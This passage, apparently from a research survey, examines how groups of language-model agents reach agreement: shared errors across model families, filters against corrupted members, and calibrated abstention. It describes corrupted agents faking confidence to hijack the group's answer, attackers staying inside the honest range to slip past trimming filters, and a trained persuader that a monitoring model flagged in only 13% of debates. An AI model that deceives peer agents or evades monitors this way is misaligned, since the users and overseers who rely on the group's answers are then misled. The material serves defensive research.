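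Mehta compared the steps that agents took as well as their answers. GPT-5 was right 85.9% of the time on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 53.1% of the time where they followed four or more. The other three models showed the same pattern. More varied sequences therefore went with lower accuracy on average, but they often led to different answers too, so the comparison does not isolate cases in which the answers matched and the sequences differed. On 38% of the questions, Llama's runs followed at least four sequences and still produced a correct majority.

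Models can agree on an answer partly because of its position in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of them. Shuffling the options separately for each member would remove this source of false agreement.

Matching reasons don't prove that an answer is correct either. The four models that gave the energy per mole all followed the same convention. In Kohli's test, asking the nine judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. A designer learns more by checking a reason against a document or a calculation than by counting how many members gave it.

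### What does mixing model families change?

Developers often choose models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. Errors are less correlated across companies, but usually only slightly. The table also includes *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models that answer questions about images, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The second study tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity.

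| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Models from different companies can also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a small comparison by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong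 on 14 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance.

Mixing model families helps most when the members are about equally good. On AIME 2024, the four-model panel in *LLMs as a Jury* scored 70.0%, while 32 samples from one model scored 43.3%. At the same average accuracy, the paper's panels of distinct models gained 12.5 to 16.7 points over repeated samples on AIME 2024, but almost nothing on AIME 2025 or GPQA. Chen found that replacing three samples of the best model with three different models of similar quality raised scores by 2.7 points on average. Across all 455 groups of three drawn from 15 models of mixed quality, majority voting scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on easier tests.

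Lower correlation does not guarantee fewer false agreements. Gorbett and colleagues show that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the more diverse partner errs 25% of the time, the probability is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. The measurements fit this arithmetic. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and a second method of reading the models' internal activity reversed the order.

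Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A designer asks each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. When the models gave their verdicts as text, up to 37% of the claims that two of them jointly accepted were false, and this check alone could establish that at least 11% were. The check misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

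## Can members protect themselves by filtering what peers say?

Better or more varied models reduce the errors that honest members start with, but they do not stop a corrupted member from introducing new errors during a discussion. An honest member can try to protect itself by choosing which peers' messages to use before it updates its answer. A fixed rule can filter numerical answers without judging who is honest, but filtering text depends on how well someone can judge which answers look right.

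### Trimming the highest and lowest numbers

When members exchange numbers, the usual rule is that each honest member drops the f lowest and f highest values it has received, where f is the largest number of corrupted members the designer expects. It then updates its own value from the rest.

Suppose a group of seven has two corrupted members, so f is 2. The honest members hold 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24, and both corrupted members send 50. The average of all seven numbers is 29.3, higher than any honest number. A member that trims the two highest and two lowest numbers keeps 21, 22 and 24 and moves to their average, 22.3. It doesn't need to know who sent the 50s. If a number above the honest range remained after trimming, the two numbers dropped from the top would also be above that range, which would require three corrupted members.

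Trimming limits the attackers' influence but doesn't remove it. The honest average was 21, and the corrupted members moved the result to 22.3 by sending 50. Sending 24 would have had the same effect.

The corrupted members can also send 50 to some peers and 0 to others. Members that receive the 0s keep 18, 20 and 21 and move to 19.7. The honest members are then at most 2.7 apart instead of 6, and further rounds bring them closer. This works because every honest member keeps the middle honest number, here 21, which is guaranteed when the group has at least 3f + 1 members.

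The method can fail when there are only six members and two are corrupted. If the honest members hold 18, 20, 22 and 24, the corrupted ones can send 0s to the lower pair and 50s to the upper pair. The lower pair keeps 18 and 20 and moves to 19, while the upper pair keeps 22 and 24 and moves to 23. If the corrupted members keep repeating the attack, the two pairs stay at 19 and 23 and never agree.

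### Trimming with language models

Anand and Pappas tested trimming on 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and a varying number of corrupted copies. The members had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, every member saw only the proposals from the previous round. With trimming, a program removed the extreme proposals before the model freely chose its next number.

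In classical theory, a suitable algorithm exists for this group of 22 with up to seven corrupted members, because 22 is 3 × 7 + 1. Without trimming, the models often failed to agree even with well under seven corrupted members, and they agreed less often as that number grew. With trimming, they agreed in nearly 100% of runs, with 30 runs for each number of corrupted members.

Anand and Pappas also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The table shows how often the honest members agreed in ten runs per setting.

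| Temperature | 2 corrupted, no filter | 2 corrupted, trimming | 4 corrupted, no filter | 4 corrupted, trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten runs are too few to estimate rates precisely. A true rate of about 70% could produce ten successes out of ten, and with two corrupted members at temperature 0.5, the unfiltered rate was 10% in this set of runs and 30% in another. Still, the advantage of trimming is too large and consistent to be chance. More rounds did not help unfiltered groups with six corrupted members, which never agreed in 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

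A designer rarely knows exactly how many members are corrupted. Anand and Pappas therefore set f to 6 when the true number was 0, 2 or 4, and the group agreed in all ten runs in each case. Even with no corrupted members, trimming raised agreement from 60% to 100%. With 15 members and f at 6, each member sees only about three numbers from the middle of the list. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from giving everyone the same few numbers to choose from, rather than from keeping attackers out.

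The attackers in these runs were easy to trim. Some were told to propose numbers near 0 and others near 50, and their instructions did not mention the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker could evade trimming by staying inside the honest range. The attackers' simple strategy also explains why trimming kept working with more than seven corrupted members. The theoretical limit means that some attack succeeds beyond it, but these attackers did not use one.

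The paper's outcome labels can mislead a reader who knows the number game of Berdoz and colleagues. Anand and Pappas use "invalid consensus" whenever the honest members fail to agree on a number. Their "valid consensus" means only that the honest members end on the same number, even if an attacker pushed it. Their game also ends after a fixed number of rounds, without a vote. In a game that ends by vote, trimming proposals would not help if corrupted members blocked the group by refusing to vote to stop.

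### When members hear only some of their peers

In a network where members hear only their neighbours, trimming extreme values can stop the group from agreeing even if everyone is honest. Suppose eight members form two groups of four, and each member is linked to the other three in its group and to one member of the other group. Everyone in one group starts with the value 10, and everyone in the other starts with 30. If each member drops the one value that differs most from its own, it drops the value from the other group every time, so no member ever changes its value. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses a network like this to show that having many links does not guarantee agreement when members trim.

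The outcome depends on whether outside information can get through the filter. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with at least r neighbours outside its group. The eight-member network is only 1-robust. The paper's theorem covers a common form of trimming in which each member drops up to F values above its own and up to F below. If no honest member has more than F corrupted neighbours, the honest members converge whenever the network is (2F + 1)-robust. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), they converge within the range of their starting values, and no member has to know the network's layout or identify the corrupted members.

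*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) reports that for every F above zero, some 2F-robust network fails, so the requirement cannot be relaxed in general. But some less robust networks do work. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for success in networks where some links carry messages in only one direction.

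Anand and Pappas tested an exact condition of this type on a network of language models by checking every possible division of the members. The network met the condition with up to four corrupted members but not with five. Within that range, the models mostly agreed without a filter, and trimming helped little. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the robustness already provided by the network's dense links. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their other experiment, in which trimming helped greatly even though every member was linked to every other.

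### Scoring peers' answers

Answers such as "safe" and "unsafe" have no highest or lowest value to trim. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) adapted trimming by having each member score its peers' answers and drop the lowest-scoring ones, a method they call Self-Anchored Consensus.

Each member first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 (clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly right). It then sends the answer to its neighbours and scores theirs, with instructions to solve the problem independently before judging. It drops up to F of the peer answers that scored below its own, starting with the lowest. Finally, it reads the remaining answers with their scores and keeps or revises its own. In the experiments, the members repeated this for six rounds.

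Suppose a member scores its own answer 0.7 and its six peers' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If F is 3, it drops the three lowest-scoring peers and keeps the one at 0.6. If it had scored its own answer only 0.25, it would have dropped just the peer at 0.2. A member with low confidence in its own answer therefore keeps almost all its peers, while an overconfident one may discard the peers that could correct it. Lee and colleagues name this overconfidence as a key way the method could fail.

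The method needs an (F + 1)-robust network, rather than the (2F + 1)-robust network required when members exchange numbers, because each member drops at most F peers instead of up to F at each end of the range. Its guarantees are also weaker, since neither of the two properties that Lee and colleagues derive ensures that the group will agree or be right.

The first is about scores. Lee and colleagues call a member reliable if it is neither hostile nor error-prone, and they assume that no reliable member has more than F unreliable neighbours. Every peer that a reliable member keeps then has a score at least as high as the lowest score this member gives to any reliable member's answer. That minimum can be low, so if the member misjudges a right answer and gives it 0.3, a wrong answer with 0.35 can survive. The guarantee also depends on how the member rates its own answer, because a weak member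 that rates its own answer below all the others drops nobody.

The second property is that after every member has ignored up to F neighbours, at least one member's messages can still reach all the others, directly or through peers. This prevents the network from splitting into isolated parts, but that member may be corrupted.

### Seven members and one false claim of certainty

Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, a confidence-based method from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Each member adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then returns the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. If six members answer "unsafe" with confidence 0.9 and one answers "safe" with confidence 1, the group returns "safe". Adding honest members would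 not help unless they also claimed complete certainty.

In the main tests, four members ran a strong model, two ran a weaker one, and one was corrupted. F was 3, to cover the two weak members and the corrupted one. The corrupted member sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and reported a confidence of 1 to CP-WBFT.

One test used commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model, GPT-4o as the weak one, and every member linked to every other. Average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% under CP-WBFT, but began and ended at 69.5% under Self-Anchored Consensus. These averages appear to include the corrupted member, so the group would average only 85.7% even if all six honest members answered every question correctly. The honest members' majority answer was right 16.7% of the time under CP-WBFT and 83.3% of the time under Self-Anchored Consensus.

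This test had only 30 questions, so the two majorities were right on 5 and 25 of them. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the true rate behind 25 out of 30 could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. The average was unchanged at the end but varied widely between rounds. The strong members' accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 66.7% after the first round and returned to 83.3% only in the sixth. It was 70.0% after the fifth, so stopping one round earlier would have made the method look worse.

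The table shows the results of all the main tests on networks where every member was linked to every other. The first two columns of figures give the strong members' accuracy before and after Self-Anchored Consensus, and the last two give the accuracy of the honest majority under each method. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Strong model | Strong members, before | Strong members, after | Honest majority, Self-Anchored Consensus | Honest majority, CP-WBFT |
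|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81 | 78 | 78.0 | 49.0 |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 83 | 82 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68 | 72 | 74.6 | 47.2 |
| Five commonsense tests | Qwen3-4B | 53 | 56 | 56.3 | 38.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74 | 67 | 76.7 | 0.0 |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 93 | 93.3 | 10.0 |

Under CP-WBFT, the corrupted member's false certainty made every member wrong on every AIME problem. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented this kind of collapse in every test, but it did less to improve on what the strong members could do alone. On the MATH sample, the honest majority ended slightly below the accuracy of a single strong member's first answer, and on AIME, the strong members lost seven points.

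The drawback of filtering is clearest on HMMT, a student mathematics competition. The group had four strong members, three corrupted ones and no weak ones. All four strong members solved every problem before they communicated, so an immediate majority vote would have been right every time, by four votes to three. After six rounds of filtering and revising, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of problems. Filtering also took 91 model calls per question, while a plain vote takes seven. When members can vote without communicating, filtering is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than that vote.

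The attack was also weak against Self-Anchored Consensus. A false confidence score can fool only a method that uses it, and it is easy to give a low score to an answer to an unrelated question. Lee and colleagues argue that corrupted members cannot manipulate scores that the receiver computes. Corrupted members cannot set those scores directly, but the receiver still has to read their text and could give a high score to a persuasive wrong argument.

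Ju and colleagues report evidence from a stronger attacker that supports this concern. Their trained persuader remained effective against existing Byzantine filters, and a language model monitoring the debates flagged it in only 13% of them, compared with 59% for the strongest earlier attack. Training the honest members worked better than filtering messages. Ju and colleagues recorded situations with an active attacker, sampled several replies from the honest model, and trained it to prefer replies that matched the answer it gave without an attacker. This largely removed the effect of both attacks. But the training rewards consistency even when the original answer was wrong, so it may also make a member harder to correct.

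### Six "Byzantine" members that were not lying

CP-WBFT did much better in tests by its developers, Zheng and colleagues, who report that it succeeded with six "Byzantine" members out of seven, when the classical limit is fewer than a third. But those six were weaker models that followed the same instructions as the seventh, including a request to assess their confidence honestly. In one version of the test, the strong member was GPT-4o mini and the other six were GPT-3.5. The experiment shows that confidence can help a group find its most competent member when no member is lying, but it doesn't test the arbitrary misbehaviour that the classical limit covers.

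The choice of questions also favoured the method, since Zheng and colleagues picked the ten for each task to separate the strong model from the weak one. When members stated their confidence in words, the group was right on 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions, depending on the network, but on only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. For the safety questions, members were asked how sure they were that they should answer, rather than how likely their answer was to be right, which may explain some of the failures.

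A second version uses a small classifier that reads each member's internal activity and estimates whether its answer is right, instead of asking the member how confident it is. With Llama 3.1 8B as the strong member and six copies of Llama 3 8B, this version chose the right answer to all ten questions on both tasks in every network. On larger test sets, the classifier itself was right about 84% to 85% of the time for mathematics and 93% to 95% for safety. A member cannot fool the classifier merely by claiming to be certain. But the designer needs access to every member's internal activity, and another organisation running a member could withhold or falsify that data.

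### Letting separate evaluators choose

Another option is to have one set of models answer the question and another score the answers, as in DecentLLMs, the system introduced in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025). Each evaluator gives every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' scores, and returns the answer with the highest result. The method assumes that honest models form a majority in both sets.

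In the main example, eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, one of them from a corrupted model. Jo and Park then added corrupted evaluators that gave this answer 100 points and every other answer 0. The system still chose a correct answer with six corrupted evaluators, but with seven it chose the corrupted model's answer, even though honest evaluators still outnumbered corrupted ones eight to seven. Seven identical sets of scores all pull the geometric median in the same direction, while the pulls from honest evaluators who disagree partly cancel out.

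Given the published scores, a plain average would have chosen the corrupted answer with six corrupted evaluators, so the geometric median tolerated just one more than the average. An ordinary median of the total scores would have chosen a right answer even with seven, because the best honest answers would have scored 66 and the corrupted one 39. This is a single example, but it shows that a more elaborate way of combining scores is not always safer.

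The corrupted answer was also easy to spot. Jo and Park made corrupted answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random, and the honest evaluators gave this one at most 39 points out of 100. The evaluators had more trouble with honest mistakes. One wrong answer got a combined score of 83.0, close to the winner's 88.2, while a right answer got only 55.6. A corrupted model that submitted a plausible error would have needed much less help from the evaluators.

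Jo and Park report that DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for systems in which members vote on one leader's proposal. Instead of running those votes, they assumed that the leader always proposed an answer from a third or halfway down the ranking, so the figures do not show an advantage over an ordinary vote. A clearer benefit is that no single leader can delay the decision. In a worst-case simulation, DecentLLMs always took about 221 seconds, while the leader-based systems took longer with each additional corrupted leader.

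### Using a member's record

A filter can also use how well each member has answered in the past. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the system's owner tests the members on questions with known answers and squares each one's accuracy to get a trust weight. A member that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 0.64. Its peers see this weight next to its messages and are instructed to follow the answer with the most trust-weighted support, rather than the one most members gave. Members cannot change their own weights, but a corrupted member can answer honestly during the test and lie later.

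*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses members that build up good reputations and then submit the same wrong answer. In the paper's example, three of ten members do this, and their answer wins if their combined reputations outweigh those of the other seven. MiniRep therefore adjusts each member's weight according to how many other members support its current answer, how a small verifying model rates that answer, and whether the text shows signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined weight of members that run the same model.

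Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks than the other filters faced. The seven kinds included members that built up trust before lying and members that changed one step of an otherwise honest calculation. On MATH problems, MiniRep was right 61.95% of the time under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions but not in the other 28, so no single weighting rule was always best.

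### Adding noise to test stability

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, average each model's replies instead of ranking members. Each model answers the same question many times, with small random changes to the numbers in it, and the system removes the most extreme replies before averaging. Members use this procedure both when they report a value to a neighbour and when they choose their own next value. If the first few replies vary a lot, the system collects more.

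The method provides a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. Suppose that under random noise with standard deviation σ, a member's most likely decision has probability at least p₁ and the next most likely has at most p₂. The most likely decision stays the same as long as the total size of the false changes in the member's input is below

(σ/2) × [z(p₁) − z(p₂)],

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.13. On a scale from 0 to 1, a corrupted neighbour that reports 0.4 instead of 0.3 cannot change the decision by itself, but one that reports 0.9 might.

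Hu and colleagues tested ten copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo in a ring, where each member received messages only from its neighbours. The attack moved the honest members' final values an average of 0.1251 from where they would otherwise have ended, and the defence reduced this distance to 0.0129. The test used fixed starting values and provides little evidence about other attacks. Repeated questioning exposes a member whose replies vary, but a member that lies deliberately can give the same false number every time.

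The certificate covers only the stability of a member's decision under interference, so it applies equally to a decision that was wrong to begin with.

### What the filters assume, and what they cannot do

Each method depends on a limit to the attack and on some ability of the honest members.

| Method | Limit on corrupted members | What has to work well |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | Fewer than a third of a fully connected group, with an upper bound known in advance | Honest models must move towards the numbers that remain |
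| Self-Anchored Consensus | At most F hostile or error-prone neighbours for each reliable member | Each member must score right answers above wrong ones |
| CP-WBFT | No fixed number, but none may fake its confidence | Members must be more confident when they are right |
| DecentLLMs | A minority of the answering models and of the evaluators | Evaluators must recognise the best answer and score it similarly |
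| MiniRep | A fixed maximum, and all must answer on time | The verifying model must notice errors, and the system must know which members run the same model |
| Randomized smoothing | No fixed number, but false reports must stay close to the true ones | Members must decide correctly when nobody interferes |

None of these conditions protects the group from a shared error, and filtering can make such an error worse. If most of the pharmacy panel wrongly rates two drugs as safe together, its members may filter out the one panellist that correctly reports the danger. Trimming has the same weakness, because it removes an extreme number whether it is deliberately false or the only correct value.

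The filters also provide no way to decline to answer. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* notes that CP-WBFT returns a single agreed answer, and DecentLLMs returns the highest-scoring answer, however low its score. In Self-Anchored Consensus, a member left with no peers to listen to keeps its own answer. If the best of ten answers about a prescription scored 30 out of 100, DecentLLMs would still send it to the pharmacy's software, with no indication that the evaluators had rated all ten poorly.

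## Can a group learn when to withhold its answer?

A group can learn when to decline if the designer first runs it on questions with known answers and checks which signs accompany its mistakes, a step statisticians call calibration. Two systems from 2026 use calibration. Conformal Social Choice measures how members spread their probabilities over the options, while ProbeGuard tests whether a unanimous answer survives opposing evidence. Both catch some false agreement among honest models, but their guarantees apply only if nobody corrupts a member after calibration.

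### From three opinions to a shortlist

Wang and colleagues built their method, Conformal Social Choice, on the linear opinion pool. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B) answer a multiple-choice question and then revise their answers three times after reading summaries of one another's replies. Each time, every model gives a probability for each option y, and a program averages these with equal weight to get P(y).

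For each new question, the system shortlists every option y with P(y) ≥ 1 − q, where P(y) is the probability the group gives to y. To set q, the designer runs the group on n questions with known answers and gives each question the score 1 − P(right answer). The designer also chooses α, the share of cases in which the shortlist may miss the right answer. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as q. The system acts if the shortlist has one option, passes the shortlist to a person if it has several, and asks for a full review if it has none.

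Suppose the pharmacy calibrates its panel on 19 past prescriptions and sets α to 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-highest score. If that score is 0.75, an option needs an average probability of at least 0.25 to stay. On a new prescription, the members report the following:

| | Safe | Safe at a lower dose | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Member 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
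| Member 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Two options remain, so the pharmacist receives "safe at a lower dose" and "unsafe". If member 3 had given the same figures as member 1, the averages would have been 0.08, 0.18 and 0.73, and the system would have acted on "unsafe".

This procedure is a form of conformal prediction. Its guarantee assumes that the new prescription and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. The probability that the group assigns to the new prescription's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The shortlist misses the right answer only if that probability is the lowest or second lowest, which happens at most 2 times in 20. The guarantee holds even if the models' stated probabilities are inaccurate.

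The guarantee covers the shortlists, averaged over all cases, not the answers the system acts on. A system that acts on 10% of cases and gets half of them wrong still meets a 95% guarantee if its longer shortlists for the other 90% always contain the right answer.

### How much false agreement the shortlist caught

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro, with ten options per question and α at 5%. The three members disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of those (23.9%) they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Including the questions on which all three were wrong from the start, they agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions. In 480 of these cases (81.9%), the final shortlist had more than one option, so the system would have referred the question to a person. It would also have referred 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the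 group agreed on the right answer.

Of the roughly 2,440 unanimous answers that the shortlist let through, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 14.6% of unanimous answers without the shortlist. The results varied greatly by subject, as the percentages in the table show.

| Subject | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Wrong ones flagged | Right ones flagged | All cases referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 32.0 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 93.8 |
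| Health | 16.7 | 88.1 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Engineering | 18.1 | 88.0 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Psychology | 17.4 | 91.2 | 43.3 | 45.9 |
| Economics | 12.1 | 62.0 | 26.5 | 26.1 |
| Chemistry | 11.3 | 82.5 | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| Physics | 9.2 | 70.7 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| Mathematics | 5.3 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

In law, the system flagged 97.5% of the wrong answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so it had hardly learned to tell them apart. Its final cut-off there was 0.003, which meant it acted only if every rival option had an average probability below 0.3%. In mathematics, the cut-off was 0.26, so a rival with an average probability of 25% would not stop it from acting. The most useful results were in chemistry and physics, where the system flagged most of the errors and few of the right answers.

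The last column comes from a version that acts as soon as a round leaves a single option. This saves model calls, but the guarantee no longer applies. Each round's shortlist may miss the right answer 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the four misses it could be as high as 20%. A designer could restore the 5% limit by allowing a miss rate of only 1.25% per round, but the shortlists would then be nearly useless in some subjects. When Wang and colleagues set the rate to 1%, the shortlists in law averaged 9.2 of the ten options after the first revision. Debate contributes to this problem because, as the members grow more certain, they give the right answer almost no probability on the questions they get wrong, and at such a strict setting those questions determine the cut-off.

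Simple probability thresholds caught false agreement about as well as the shortlist did. A rule that acted only when the leading option had a probability of at least 0.95 flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. In mathematics, it caught 21 of the 35 unanimous errors, while the shortlist caught 4. The rule also made about 36 more unnecessary referrals than the shortlist, which is worthwhile for a pharmacy that considers one wrong answer as bad as 20 referrals. The shortlist's other advantages are its guarantee and the list of remaining options it gives to the person who takes over.

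Wang and colleagues repeated part of the test with Amazon Nova Pro in place of Qwen3 32B. The shortlist flagged 77.4% of 424 unanimous errors, so the main result did not depend on one set of models. But in physics, the shortlists contained the right answer 90.5% to 92.6% of the time, short of the 95% target.

### Testing whether a unanimous answer holds up

Debate removes much of the disagreement that an abstention rule could use. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2% on a fixed set of 291 cases. Most of this convergence came from seeing the other members' verdicts and having a second chance to answer. Seeing the full debate, including the arguments, added only 4.3 percentage points more. This loss of disagreement is another reason to keep the members' first answers.

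Some groups are unanimous from the start, which leaves no disagreement to record. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, designed ProbeGuard mainly for this case. They added it to an existing medical system that draws eight answers, each with its reasons, from one model (Qwen3-8B in the main tests). If the answers differ, the system looks up medical texts on the disputed points and asks the model again, for up to eight rounds.

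On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched in the first round on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, 79.0% of the unanimous first-round answers were wrong. Later agreement was even less reliable on MedQA, where 58.2% of the answers settled in the fourth round were wrong. The system's instructions may have contributed, because in later rounds they told the model to answer "towards lower entropy", which amounts to asking the copies to agree.

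ProbeGuard first checks whether the eight sets of reasons support one another. A fixed rule extracts up to three concluding sentences from each set by matching words such as "therefore" and "correct". A second model then estimates e(i,j), the probability that conclusion i implies conclusion j. Each of the 28 pairs is scored by the smaller of e(i,j) and e(j,i), so a pair scores well only if each conclusion implies the other. The overall score is the average across pairs.

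This check is weak on its own. Given one right and one wrong unanimous answer from MedQA, it ranks the right one higher 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The extraction rule may be one cause. In Wang, Wang and Yang's example, the extracted sentence restates the chosen option and leaves out most of the argument for it, so two members with conflicting reasons could produce nearly the same sentence.

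In the other check, the model writes two to four search queries meant to find evidence against the consensus answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. All eight copies then read these documents and answer again, with instructions to take the challenge seriously but change their answer only if the evidence warrants it. ProbeGuard records the share of copies that keep the original answer.

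In one case, a patient developed pneumonia a week after entering hospital with a stroke. All eight copies first answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, and did not account for the week on the ward. After searches on pneumonia caught in hospital, all eight switched to the right answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

Across three medical tests, the majority abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The documents caused most of this difference. On MedQA, the challenging instruction without documents changed no majority, and unrelated documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong answers. Relevant documents with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones, close to the rates for the full check.

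Even so, an answer that the check overturns may well have been right, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. On MedQA, the check overturned 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. A reversal raises the probability that the original answer was wrong from 13% to only about 34%. If the system withheld only the overturned answers, 12.2% of the rest would still be wrong. ProbeGuard gets more information from the check by using the share of copies that changed their answers, even when the majority answer stayed the same. It also adds the score for the reasons.

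### A certified error rate

ProbeGuard's guarantee concerns selective risk, the error rate among the answers it gives, which is closer to what a pharmacy needs than a guarantee about shortlists. The method tries 20 cut-offs for the combined score on calibration questions. For each cut-off, it counts the questions n that score above it and the errors E among them, and calculates

p = Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ E],

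the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were α. It then uses the cut-off that answers the most questions among those with a small enough p.

Suppose 200 calibration questions pass a cut-off and the designer wants an error rate of at most 15%. ProbeGuard tests 20 cut-offs for questions that were unanimous at once and 20 for those that became unanimous later, so it requires p to be no more than 0.05/40, or 0.00125. With 200 questions, this allows at most 15 errors, so the observed error rate must be 7.5% or lower to certify a limit of 15%. The chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit is then at most 5%, provided that future questions are independent draws from the same source as the calibration questions.

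With an error limit of 15%, ProbeGuard answered an average of 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions over 50 random splits of the data, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The questions it answered made up about 32% of all MedQA questions. The limit was easy to meet because only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong. A system that answered every unanimous question would also have met it, although it could not have proved this from so few calibration questions. ProbeGuard's benefit was lowering the error rate from 13.4% to 9.0%, which required withholding 44.7% of the unanimous answers. With 875 calibration questions, ProbeGuard could also certify a limit of 10%, but it then answered only 21.9% of the unanimous questions.

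An error guarantee that holds on average can fail for a subgroup. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the answers ProbeGuard gave were wrong, above the 15% limit. Only 42 questions belonged to that specialty, so the figure is uncertain, but a hospital that sent mainly emergency cases to the system could not rely on the guarantee. The method also could not certify any cut-off when Wang, Wang and Yang calibrated it on a mixture of MedQA and the medical questions from MMLU-Pro.

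### Reporting that a debate has not converged

A group can also decide during a debate whether to continue, stop with an answer or report that it has none. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, does this with a test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, a judging model gives the members' positions a score s from 0 to 1 for how closely they align. The system adds up

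Λ = log[f₁(s₁)/f₀(s₁)] + log[f₁(s₂)/f₀(s₂)] + …,

where f₁ describes how scores are distributed in debates that have converged and f₀ how they are distributed in those that have not. With both error rates set to 5%, the system declares consensus when Λ reaches 2.94 and no consensus when it falls to −2.94. After eight rounds without either, it stops and labels the result "capped".

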